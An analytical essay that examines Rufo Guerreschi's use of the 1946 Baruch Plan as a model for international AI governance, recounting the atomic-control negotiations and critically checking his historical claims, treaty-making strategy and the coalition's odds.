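# Rufo Guerreschi's use of the 1946 Baruch Plan as a model for AI governance

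## What was proposed in 1946 and why the Soviet Union refused

Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist, founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of NGOs and advisers, in July 2024. He argues that AI needs an international body about as powerful as the one the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946, and that a better way of making the treaty could succeed where that proposal failed.

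In the first year after Hiroshima, governments openly discussed "international control", which meant transferring atomic weapons, materials and factories from individual countries to an international body. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) recounts that Stalin agreed in late December to a United Nations commission on the subject. The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. Its mandate covered both the elimination of atomic weapons from national armaments and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", and the United States and the Soviet Union each later claimed that it supported their own plan.

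### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, which asked five consultants to work out what international control of atomic energy would involve. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three executives, from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric. They worked almost full time for seven weeks, toured the plants at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March 1946. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer did the most to shape it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The State Department released it on 28 March as a basis for discussion,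 without adopting it as policy.

In 1946 the consultants started with the obvious scheme, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to enforce it, but gave it up. Their first difficulty was that producing atomic power and making bombs involve many of the same steps, so an inspector in a nationally owned reactor would have to judge what the owners meant to do with the plutonium.

Inspection would also have required a large staff. One estimate put 300 inspectors in a single diffusion plant, which separates out uranium-235, the isotope needed for bombs. They would have to check people as well as gauges, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also expected a force that only did policing to fall behind the technology, since inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that runs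 on a principle they don't know. Suspicion made these problems worse, because a government that feared its neighbour was cheating had a reason to cheat too.

The board still wanted inspection, but to keep it manageable, it proposed that only an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, be allowed to mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and the rest of the world would not have to wait to see where the ore went. The board called such a mine a "red light". The idea depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring in few places.

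The Authority would own or lease the world's workable uranium and thorium (a metal which a uranium-fuelled reactor can turn into explosive material). It would run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, partly so that nobody else would understand the dangers before it did.

Everything less dangerous would stay in national or private hands under licence. That meant research reactors, the radioactive tracers used in medicine, and in time power stations burning "denatured" fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with a substance that makes it unusable in bombs until removed. The board estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such power station would need about two or three years to make a few weapons. The Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power, and the other half would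 be open to competition. The Authority's engineers would do much of the inspecting during ordinary visits. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might take the evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let them in.

Denaturing was the weak part of the proposal. The US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) records that public questions about the method led General Leslie Groves of the Manhattan Project to have a panel of the project's scientists reassess it by 9 April.

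The board also had to consider that a government might seize the Authority's plants on its soil. A United Nations guard could be no more than a token, so the charter would instead spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". A state that seized those within its borders would gain no head start, because its rivals would have similar plants within theirs. Security under this design depends on every major power being equally close to a bomb, and on everyone being able to see when one of them seizes the plants.

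For the transition from an American monopoly, Barnard and colleagues insisted that control of raw materials come first and left most of the remaining schedule to negotiation. Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset, or at any particular date. The board openly said that if the plan broke down at any point in the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position", since its plants would still be standing on American soil. This was a reassurance to American readers, but the State Department then published the document for everyone to read.

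### What Baruch changed

Bernard Baruch, who had served American presidents since the First World War, represented the United States on the new commission. He presented the plan at the commission's opening meeting on 14 June 1946, in a speech printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Much of the plan follows the report closely. The Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity and license the rest. Plants and stockpiles would be spread around the world, and the line between dangerous and safe activities could be revised.

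His main addition was punishment. The report's scheme gave warning of a violation and left other nations to respond, "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant it had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with its work;
- running a dangerous project without its licence or against the licence's terms.

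Baruch also raised the possibility of punishing individuals, on the model of the Nuremberg trials. He said the penalties should be as serious as the nations wished and as immediate and certain as possible, but he did not specify them.

The United Nations Charter allows the Security Council to impose penalties only if all five permanent members concur, so either the Soviet Union or the United States could veto its own punishment. Baruch demanded that this veto not apply to atomic energy, saying, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left the Council little time to debate. He left open which body would decide on punishment instead, and by what majority.

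The speech also set out the order of steps, but gave no dates. Nations would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Only then would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. Until the treaty was ratified, it would disclose only what other delegations needed to understand the proposal.

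### The Gromyko plan

Five days later, on 19 June, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko answered with a three-page treaty text, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). He went through its terms again two years later, at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons in any circumstances, or to make or store them. Within three months of the treaty taking effect, they would destroy all their stocks of finished and unfinished weapons. A violation would count as a most serious international crime against humanity, and each party would pass laws within six months to punish it severely.

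In June 1946 only the United States had stocks of atomic weapons to destroy, so in practice the three-month clause applied to it alone. Questions of control would come afterwards, and Gromyko submitted a separate paper the same day on how the commission might organise its work on them.

Gromyko repeated that July that, under the principle of sovereignty, nations would themselves punish violators within their borders, according to a press report, Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. By the end of the month he was complaining that he had been misread. The New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a closed meeting his plan also presupposed action by the Security Council, with sanctions if necessary. This clarified his position, but the council could act only with the consent of all five permanent members, so the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over the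 punishment of any violator, including itself. Gromyko added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee anything.

Few on the American side took the plan at face value. In *501.BC Atomic/6–2646*, Smith (1946), the ambassador in Moscow, called it "thoroughly disingenuous" and thought it was meant to win the moral lead while obscuring what he saw as the basic issue, inspection. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing earlier weapons bans that warring states had ignored, beginning with the ban on poisoning wells.

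| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Working controls and agreed penalties first, American bombs last | Ban first, all stocks destroyed within three months, controls afterwards |
| Inspection | By the Authority, mostly as part of its work as owner and licenser | Not among the draft's terms; the Soviet Union offered it in 1947 |
| Ownership | The Authority owns or manages all dangerous plants and controls uranium and thorium | Stays with nations |
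| Punishment | Penalties fixed by treaty, with no veto over punishing a violator | National laws, then Security Council sanctions, with the veto over punishing a violator intact |

### The Soviet objections

Historians dispute how far the reasons the Soviets gave were their real ones, but those reasons were consistent. Gromyko argued that control only makes sense as a way of enforcing a ban, so the ban has to come first. Some objected that a ban alone invites cheating. He answered that one could say the same of any treaty, and that states sign treaties anyway. That is true, but it does not address the American board's reason for treating atomic energy as a special case, which was that a country's lawful peaceful plants would already give a cheater much of a weapons programme.

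Dmitry Manuilsky, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine, made the same case with an analogy at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). He joked that if Chicago wanted to stop the slaughter of cattle, it would forbid it, and only the butchers would propose that the city first take control of the ore used to make their knives. The analogy assumes that secret bomb-making would be about as easy to notice as a working slaughterhouse.

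Soviet objections were angriest on the question of ownership. Gromyko described the Authority as "a sort of international trust" under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. He had told the Security Council in March 1947 that unlimited control by an international authority meant unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* on Papers Past. He also accused Washington of wanting to keep the bomb to put pressure on other states, especially the Soviet Union.

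The Soviet objection about timing had some merit. Baruch's speech contains a fairly detailed programme for uranium and thorium, which would have sent the Authority's geologists into Soviet territory early. But it gives no date for anyone to take control of the plants making nuclear fuel, and the plants that mattered in 1946 were American. According to Gromyko, when Soviet delegates asked for a date, the Americans replied that the stages were a special question for later.

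In 1947 the Soviet Union shifted its position and proposed international inspection of all existing plants producing nuclear fuel, starting as soon as a treaty came into force. It then accepted two amendments that would create the control agency before inspections began and cover mines at the same time as plants. By then the two sides were arguing less about whether to have inspectors than about who would own the inspected sites and who could block the punishment of a state caught breaking the rules. In June 1948 Philip Jessup, speaking for the United States, attributed the Soviet refusal to national sovereignty, not to doubt that the majority's plan would work, according to a note in the US Department of State's *501.BC Atomic/6–1148* (1948).

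### The votes, and two meanings of "veto"

The Soviet Union abstained on 30 December 1946, when the commission approved the essential principles of the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none. It did not veto the plan in the Security Council that month, although some accounts say it did. The commission had resolved in November to report to the council by 31 December, as Gromyko told Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says he "figuratively walked out" of the discussions on 17 December, saying he needed more time for study. He returned for the closing debate.

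In May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission sent the Security Council its third report, which declared a deadlock and recommended suspending the commission's work. The United States moved that the council approve the majority's findings and proposals from all three of the commission's reports. On 22 June nine members voted in favour and two, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine, voted against. The Soviet Union was a permanent member, so its vote vetoed the motion.

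Canada then offered a resolution that only passed the reports on to the General Assembly. Gromyko maintained that this too was a matter of substance, and so open to a veto, but he had said he would not press the point. The resolution passed nine to none, with the same two states abstaining. The US Department of State had drafted both steps beforehand and thought a Soviet vote in favour "unlikely". It wanted the debate chiefly to show the world that the majority's proposals were sound and that the Soviet Union was refusing them.

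The word "veto" is sometimes used for two different powers, the power to block punishment for violating the treaty and the power to refuse to join it. Baruch wanted to abolish the first for states that had joined. He could not abolish the need for a state to consent before a treaty binds it, and he did not try. Under the American plan, the Authority would come into being only once nations had ratified its charter. If the motion of 22 June had passed, the Soviet Union could still have refused to sign, and nobody would have gained the right to enter a Soviet mine. Every state has this freedom to refuse, which does not come from the Security Council's rules. The American plan in effect asked the Soviet Union to consent to giving up its protection against punishment, in a council where it had just lost by nine votes to two.

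The General Assembly debated the reports in Paris that November. According to a UN record, the French delegate reminded the Security Council in 1949 that the commission had declared itself deadlocked and asked to stop work until its permanent members found some basis for agreement. They had found none by August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The test came less than three and a half years after Lilienthal's board wrote, in March 1946, that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

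## What Guerreschi takes from 1946

The Baruch Plan failed, but Guerreschi's argument depends only on the United States having proposed it. If the country leading an arms race once offered to put its best weapon under an international body's control, anyone who calls a similar treaty for AI impossible has to explain what has changed.

### From Hiroshima to official policy in ten months

Guerreschi (2024) says in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* that AI's dangers are growing quickly, with capabilities and investment having increased five- to tenfold a year for seven years. He expects dangerous AI to be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because AI helps its makers build stronger AI and may end up beyond anyone's control.

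He then compares the United States and China to the two rivals of 1946. Each claims to be morally superior, and he thinks most of the world believes neither. He argues that even if one side were better, the danger of AI spreading unregulated would oblige it to compromise. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he adds that a perfectly safe AI from one laboratory would not matter unless every leading laboratory had to use the same method, and that a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025), he names a second danger, the concentration of power and wealth, and concludes that only a bold new global organisation could deal with both.

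Guerreschi's remaining premises are that the atomic scientists foresaw that bombs would multiply and grow, and that they convinced Harry Truman, a president he calls "pragmatic". He is right that the policy developed quickly. In his covering letter to Secretary of State James Byrnes in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) dated his committee's appointment to 7 January. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations five months later, ten months after Hiroshima. Guerreschi concludes that a proposal can go from unthinkable to official policy in under a year.

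I think that much is sound as history, and Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar conclusion with a warning attached.

Radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that support can be "tenuous and cynical", according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023). An offer made partly for show still proves that such a plan can become policy, but it is weaker evidence that a government would carry one out. Baruch's plan also let the United States keep its bombs until the last step, so Truman risked less than Guerreschi's account suggests.

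Guerreschi often points out that Baruch spoke on the day Donald Trump was born. The date is correct, but none of his premises depends on it. In a fundraising update, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI openly listed the coincidence as a "historical destiny angle" for a pitch to Trump.

### An "Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI"

In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, announced a company that would build only safe superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human minds at almost all intellectual tasks. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi compared him to the Los Alamos physicists who wanted to go on to the hydrogen bomb, and urged him to follow Oppenheimer instead. He suggested that Sutskever could write "a sort of" Acheson-Lilienthal Report for AI with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two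 pioneers of deep learning, and some political scientists.

Oppenheimer's record is less consistent than this. He let Edward Teller work on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos during the war, and his well-known opposition to it dates from 1949. Guerreschi also credits Acheson and Lilienthal with offices they did not yet hold, and describes the other contributors as top nuclear scientists, though Oppenheimer was the only physicist on Lilienthal's board. The mistake about the offices doesn't matter, but the one about the board matters a little, because the State Department had commissioned its members and let them into secret plants, and worried scientists writing on their own initiative would have neither advantage.

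The 1946 report was useful largely because it identified uranium as something to control. An AI version would also need to identify something to control. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio suggests high-end chips, since very few companies make them. He adds that controlling chips could fail if someone found a way to train AI with far less computing power.

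### Three agencies in place of one Authority

Before he founded the coalition, Guerreschi designed his proposed institutions in a project called the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. His design divides the work of a single treaty organisation among three agencies.

In *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states*, Guerreschi broadly keeps the 1946 division of labour. International bodies would manage every dangerous part of AI development, and states and companies would keep a role in the rest. The AI Safety Agency would set worldwide safety standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, including research on it. It would have the powers proposed for the Atomic Development Authority to inspect, to license and to decide where dangerous activity begins.

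The Global Public Benefit AI Lab would be a joint venture of states and technology firms. It would build leading AI that humans can control, do safety research, and pay dividends to member states and their citizens. Its role corresponds to the Authority's as owner, operator and researcher. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* names the European physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER as models, but calls the Baruch Plan the most appropriate.

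Guerreschi's lab only partly resembles the Authority, which would have had a monopoly. The lab would aim at "leadership or co-leadership", which implies rivals, and the firms that joined would keep developing their own systems within limits. The lab would also have no equivalent of the Authority's planned control of uranium. It would rely on investment, diplomacy and deals with countries that host the chip industry, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, to secure chips.

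One of the Authority's powers does carry over to Guerreschi's proposal. The Authority alone would have researched atomic explosives, and Guerreschi's organisation might research superintelligence. Under the 2024 plan, after wide participation, the organisation could relax its rules against losing control or even release a superintelligence deliberately. By 2026 he was calling for a treaty that "reliably prevents" superintelligence, which is much closer to a ban.

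The IT Security Agency has no real precedent from 1946. It would develop and certify secure systems for diplomatic communications and for controlling advanced AI and social media. According to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Trustless Computing Certification Body*, the agency is also a separate project that Guerreschi had been promoting for years. It could support the Authority's inspections, since inspectors need equipment that both sides trust, but it would inherit none of the Authority's powers.

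Guerreschi's keynote gives $15 billion or more as the long-term cost of the whole organisation, including its laboratory, but the plan for the laboratory treats that sum as an initial investment. An initial investment fits his reasoning better. He expected the leading American companies to spend about $10 billion on single training runs the following year, and he thought the laboratory's budget would have to grow five- to tenfold each year to keep up. At the lower rate, $15 billion becomes $375 billion after two years. In a later funding appeal in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, he asks for a laboratory funded at "several hundred billion dollars".

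### The endorsements

In his 2026 forum post, Guerreschi lists five people who he says have independently called for or endorsed the Baruch Plan as a model for AI. He says that none of them belongs to his coalition. The evidence that they favour the model is weaker than the list makes it seem.

Guerreschi quotes Bengio as calling the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore" for averting a global catastrophe, and attributes the quote to a July 2024 podcast. The same words appear in Bengio's essay on arguments against AI safety, where they refer to international treaties in general. Just before them, Bengio mentions the Baruch Plan in a parenthesis as a "particularly interesting" case for understanding why treaties sometimes fail. So Bengio supports treaties, but he does not propose the Baruch Plan as a template.

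The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew an analogy between the Baruch Plan and the need for global coordination to stop harmful AI from spreading. That analogy falls short of a call for an authority that owns laboratories.

For the other three, the only source is Guerreschi's summary. He says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggested the model in a podcast in December 2023. He also says that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each "referenced" it, but he gives no date or wording for either. The list shows that the comparison occurs to well-known people in AI, but not that they agree on what to copy.

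### Checking the history

Guerreschi says in his keynote that by 1951 both the United States and the Soviet Union were making bombs 3,000 times as destructive as the one dropped on Hiroshima. That date is about ten years too early. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT.

| Year | Largest test | Approximate yield | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
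| 1951 | Greenhouse George (United States) | 225 kilotons | 15 |
| 1952 | Ivy Mike (United States) | 10.4 megatons | 700 |
| 1961 | Tsar Bomba (Soviet Union) | 50 megatons | 3,300 |

The largest Soviet test of 1951 was only about 40 kilotons. Comparing yields also exaggerates the difference in destruction, because the area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. By that measure, even the 1961 bomb was only about 220 times as destructive as the Hiroshima bomb.

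The scientists' forecast still holds after this correction, since a 700-fold increase in seven years is alarming enough. The correction does more to weaken the comparison with AI. Guerreschi sets the 3,000-fold rise in six years, or nearly fourfold a year, beside AI's growth of five to ten times a year, so the two rates look similar. The bomb's real increase to 1951 was about 1.6-fold a year. If his AI figures are right, AI has been growing much faster than the bomb did, which makes his case more urgent but also means the bomb is a less close precedent.

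He also says that a board of eleven states, five permanent and six elected for two years, would have governed the Authority with no veto. This was the membership of the Security Council in 1946. Neither Baruch's speech nor the Acheson-Lilienthal Report prescribes such a board for the Authority. The mistake matters somewhat because Guerreschi cites the plan as a precedent for giving powerful states extra weight in his own organisation.

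The phrase "federal and democratic world government" is an overstatement. Guerreschi concedes that the Authority lacked checks and balances and an elected parliament, but he defends the phrase in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?* by saying that the Authority would have had a virtual monopoly on violence, the usual definition of a state. However, nations would have kept their armies, and the guards at the Authority's plants would have been a token force. He is right that Baruch looked beyond atomic weapons. The UN commission's mandate, which *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* reproduces, also covered other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", but Baruch expressed only a hope that control of those would follow.

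Guerreschi calls the scheme federal because, he says, it left nuclear activity and its control to states and their companies. But the Authority would have owned or managed the dangerous plants itself. This error matters because the Soviet Union objected most angrily to international ownership. Guerreschi also makes the two sides look closer than they were by describing the Gromyko plan, which had no international owner, as a similar proposal.

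Guerreschi's most important claim about 1946 is that the Baruch Plan failed to pass the vetoes of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Four of the five supported it. The fifth, the Soviet Union, could have stayed out of the treaty however it voted, and its dispute with Baruch was over whether permanent members could veto the punishment of a violator. Guerreschi treats the obstacle as a veto over adopting the treaty. He designs his constituent assembly, a meeting of delegates who would write the new body's charter, to avoid such a veto, but no voting procedure would have made Stalin sign.

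### Whether foresight or catastrophe opened the way

Guerreschi argues that the plans of 1946 came about "not so much because of Hiroshima" as because scientists foresaw what was coming. This is his answer to the many people who doubt that governments will restrain AI before it causes a disaster. If he is right, good warnings might be enough to persuade governments to act first.

Scientists proposed international control early. Zaidi and Dafoe date the physicist Niels Bohr's proposals to July 1944. A memo by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, followed in September, ten months before the first bomb test. Neither became policy. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's approach that month and agreed to have him watched in case he leaked secrets. All the official American plans that Zaidi and Dafoe list came after August 1945, beginning with one by Bush that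 November. Much of the thinking already existed in 1944, but Hiroshima, the end of the war and the end of secrecy about the bomb all came before the official plans.

Even Oppenheimer, whom Guerreschi credits with foresight, seems to have counted on the bomb's visible effects. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he hoped that the world, after seeing them, would turn against atomic weapons as it had turned against poison gas. Governments had largely disregarded an 1899 ban on gas projectiles. After the chlorine attacks of the First World War, they took the Geneva Protocol more seriously, and the major powers mostly refrained from using gas in the Second World War.

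Guerreschi's view still has some merit. Hiroshima alone could just as easily have led Americans to guard their nuclear monopoly. Scientists gave them a reason not to by warning that the monopoly would be short and the next bombs much bigger. This foresight shaped the proposal, but people were probably willing to consider it because two cities had been destroyed.

Guerreschi cites polls in which 63% of American voters think humans are likely to lose control of AI and 77% support a strong international treaty. Bohr had no comparable public support, since almost nobody knew the bomb existed. Polls are still a long way from a president making an offer, and 1946 gives no example of a government making one because of warnings alone.

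## How he proposes to avoid a second failure

Guerreschi blames the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan on the order in which the negotiators sought consent. In his June 2024 keynote, he argued that the approval of each permanent member of the Security Council should be "the end goal and not the starting-point" of making a treaty, because otherwise any one of them can stop the work before it begins. He thinks requiring their approval at the start also ended every attempt to reform the United Nations since 1945.

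Guerreschi is wrong about UN reform, but the exception to his claim supports his proposal. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change by the end of August 1965. A large majority can therefore act first and win the great powers' agreement later, at least when those powers give up as little as they did then.

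### Seven states, then the rest

His remedy is the constituent assembly, which would write the new body's charter. It would start outside the United Nations, because he thinks the Security Council has lost much of its authority.

As few as seven states from different parts of the world would agree on the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it, then invite all the others. In March 2024, Guerreschi wrote in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* that he was close to gathering five to seven states and that dozens more would follow fairly easily. That July, the Trustless Computing Association said in its *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* that it planned to recruit NGOs first and states afterwards. By autumn 2026, Guerreschi was reporting ten member NGOs, and his progress reports list no member states.

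In the assembly, the votes of richer, more populous and more powerful states would carry more weight until the world closed its gaps in literacy and internet access, which it would have to do within a fixed number of years. Guerreschi gives no formula for the weighting. His reason, that three billion people are illiterate or offline, might justify discounting some countries' votes for a while, but it doesn't explain why a country with more AI should get extra votes. That part is a concession to power, as he more or less acknowledges.

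In their March 2024 essay *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Savio propose that the charter become binding once 65% of the participating states ratify it. Each state seems to count once at this stage, so neither the United States nor China could block the charter. If ratification were weighted by economic output, the two could block it together, because they produce about 43% of the world's output and blocking would take just over 35% of the weight.

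States and AI laboratories that join early would receive "massive economic and sovereignty benefits", partly through the shared laboratory. This gives small countries a good reason to join early, but the benefits should matter least to the United States and China, which already have leading laboratories.

In the March essay, the United States and China could join at any time, on equal terms or with "moderately higher decision-making power". By June, Guerreschi would admit them only together, which would reassure each that the treaty won't restrict it while its rival keeps advancing. But either country could then keep the other out by refusing to join, even though he designed the assembly to avoid a veto over adopting the treaty.

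### The American precedent

Guerreschi's main model is the making of the United States Constitution. He notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once suggested it as a "platonic ideal" for the purpose. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in September 1786 and called for a larger convention. Twelve of the thirteen states sent delegates to Philadelphia the next year, and they worked there for almost four months. Guerreschi's account says about two.

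The parallel is good on one point. The Articles of Confederation, the states' earlier agreement, required all thirteen legislatures to consent to any amendment, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone had blocked a federal import duty. The Philadelphia delegates ignored the rule. Their constitution would take effect once special conventions in nine of the thirteen states (69%) had ratified it. New Hampshire became the ninth on 21 June 1788.

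However, the constitution took effect only among the states that had ratified it, and four had not:

| State | Ratified | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 25 June 1788 | 89 to 79 |
| New York | 26 July 1788 | 30 to 27 |
| North Carolina | 21 November 1789 | 194 to 77 |
| Rhode Island | 29 May 1790 | 34 to 32 |

North Carolina joined the union after Congress had proposed a bill of rights. Rhode Island joined days after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it. That threat worked because Rhode Island had less than 2% of the country's population and the union surrounded it. The likely holdouts from an AI treaty are the world's two largest economies, and a trade embargo against them would probably hurt the members more.

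Virginia is the more awkward case for Guerreschi. It was the most populous state, it had issued the invitation to Annapolis, and its delegates brought the draft that the Philadelphia convention debated. So the American process began with the strongest participant, whereas his would begin with seven countries that might include none of the strong ones.

He also cites the Swiss federation. Its 1848 constitution bound the cantons that voted against it, but most of those cantons had lost a civil war to the majority the year before.

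### Whom a two-thirds treaty would bind

His modern precedent is the International Criminal Court. He credits the World Federalist Movement, an NGO, and Trinidad and Tobago with starting a campaign that grew to 1,600 NGOs and 124 member states. The court reached 125 members when Ukraine joined in January 2025, though Hungary, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that year that they would leave. The court is evidence that small states and activists can turn an idea for a treaty into a working institution.

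The United States, China, Russia and India have not joined the International Criminal Court. The United States signed the court's treaty but declared in 2002 that it would not ratify it, and has since imposed sanctions on court officials. Britain and France are the only permanent members of the Security Council that belong to the court.

The court can prosecute citizens of non-member states for crimes committed on the territory of a member, or of another state that has accepted its jurisdiction. Ukraine had accepted it years before joining, which allowed the court to issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited the following year.

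Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations take part in an AI assembly and 129 of them, just over two thirds, ratify a ban on superintelligence, but the United States and China do not. The treaty comes into force, but under the ordinary law of treaties it binds only the states that ratified it, even though the other 64 also sat in the assembly and voted on the text. Every leading American and Chinese laboratory could lawfully keep working on superintelligence at home.

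The 129 would still have some leverage. They could keep unlicensed models out of their markets, and the Netherlands could refuse to sell the machines that print advanced chips. Guerreschi and Savio count on such pressure, and argue that the organisation would be worth having even if the superpowers never joined. Taiwan makes 80 to 90% of AI chips by Guerreschi's estimate, but it is not a UN member and depends on American support for its defence. The pressure could slow the race and make it more expensive, but it would not give anyone the right to inspect American data centres.

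Something very similar has already happened with nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning them. It came into force in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

Guerreschi accepts much of this. He calls the participation of all five permanent members "very important and even essential", but replies that their consent should come at the end of the process. That order is reasonable, and the 1963 vote supports it. However, his reply does not explain why Washington or Beijing would eventually accept limits on its most valuable technology in a charter that others had drafted. If the Baruch Plan failed because of conflicting interests, as many historians think, a different procedure would only delay the same refusal.

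### From the assembly to Trump's circle

In January 2025 the assembly was still central to his plan. In a post introducing his coalition, Guerreschi wrote that "we can't rely either on China and the US defining such a treaty". He argued that outsiders could not judge the progress of the talks until the two powers published a finished text, and that other states would refuse to obey strict bans and inspections they had not helped define. In the same post he promised Trump and Xi that they would be remembered as the greatest statesmen ever, so he already wanted them involved, though not to write the treaty.

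A year later he had reversed the order. In his 2026 forum post he wrote that "it is all in the hands of two men". He thought Xi was unlikely to accept a treaty that others led, and that Trump certainly wouldn't. The campaign now aims to persuade Trump to lead a treaty with Xi, under the name Deal of the Century. It works through about a dozen people who might sway Trump, among them Vice President JD Vance, Altman, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. Guerreschi describes this as a "major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion".

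The assembly is almost absent from the later plan. The 2026 post still promises "a more effective treaty-making model" than that of 1946, but it mentions neither an assembly nor seven founding states. In a draft programme for a June symposium, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI asks whether anyone can design a treaty-making process "that both the US and China would sign". If Trump and Xi agreed to call an assembly and let it write the charter, the process would again start with great-power consent, which Guerreschi blamed for the failure of 1946. Both of his reasons for distrusting a treaty defined by the two powers would also apply.

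Still, the new order is probably better, as the example of the 129 states suggests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead from the outset, with limits on the scale of AI training and on dangerous research.

### The coalition's odds

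In a 2025 appeal to effective altruists, a community that tries to compare charitable causes by their expected results, the coalition estimated the new plan's chances of success. It put the chance of influencing Trump at 5 to 15%, and the chance that he succeeds if influenced at 10 to 30%.

Multiplying the low figures gives 0.5%, and multiplying the high ones gives 4.5%. The coalition's overall figure is 1 to 3%, a slightly narrower range with a similar midpoint.

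The coalition gives no derivation for its inputs, and the second one has to cover four steps. Xi would have to accept binding terms, the two governments would have to agree on a text, two thirds of the US Senate would have to consent, and both countries would have to comply. If each step had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 13%, already near the bottom of the coalition's range.

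In the appeal, the coalition calls the expected value "essentially infinite" and says that even a 0.1% chance of success would beat almost any other use of the money. Yet it gives conventional advocacy the same 0.1% chance and values that at "near zero", although an infinite prize would make both values infinite. The coalition could more sensibly have argued from cost, since it was asking for $100,000 to $500,000 and put a typical large advocacy effort at $10 million to $100 million. It also gave the world perhaps twelve months before the race became unstoppable, a period that has now passed while the campaign continues.

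### Objections and replies

Commenters on the 2026 post were mostly doubtful. One thought the team should use its influence to help remove Trump from office, because OpenAI had far more money to spend on him and so would get to write the rules. Guerreschi replied that removal was very unlikely, and that Vance, who would take over, would suit the plan even better. He said incentives other than money could move Trump, and linked to a list of 22 reasons for thinking so.

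The commenter complained that the list kept treating evidence against a treaty as evidence for one. For instance, it presents Trump's approval rating of around 36% as a sign that he needs a dramatic achievement. The commenter compared this to backing a gambler because he is ten thousand dollars in debt and needs a win. Guerreschi answered that low ratings make it easier for trusted people with a good plan to persuade Trump.

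I think the commenter's logic is right, because needing a success doesn't make anyone better at choosing one. Guerreschi's reply could still be true, but only if people Trump trusts bring him the plan.

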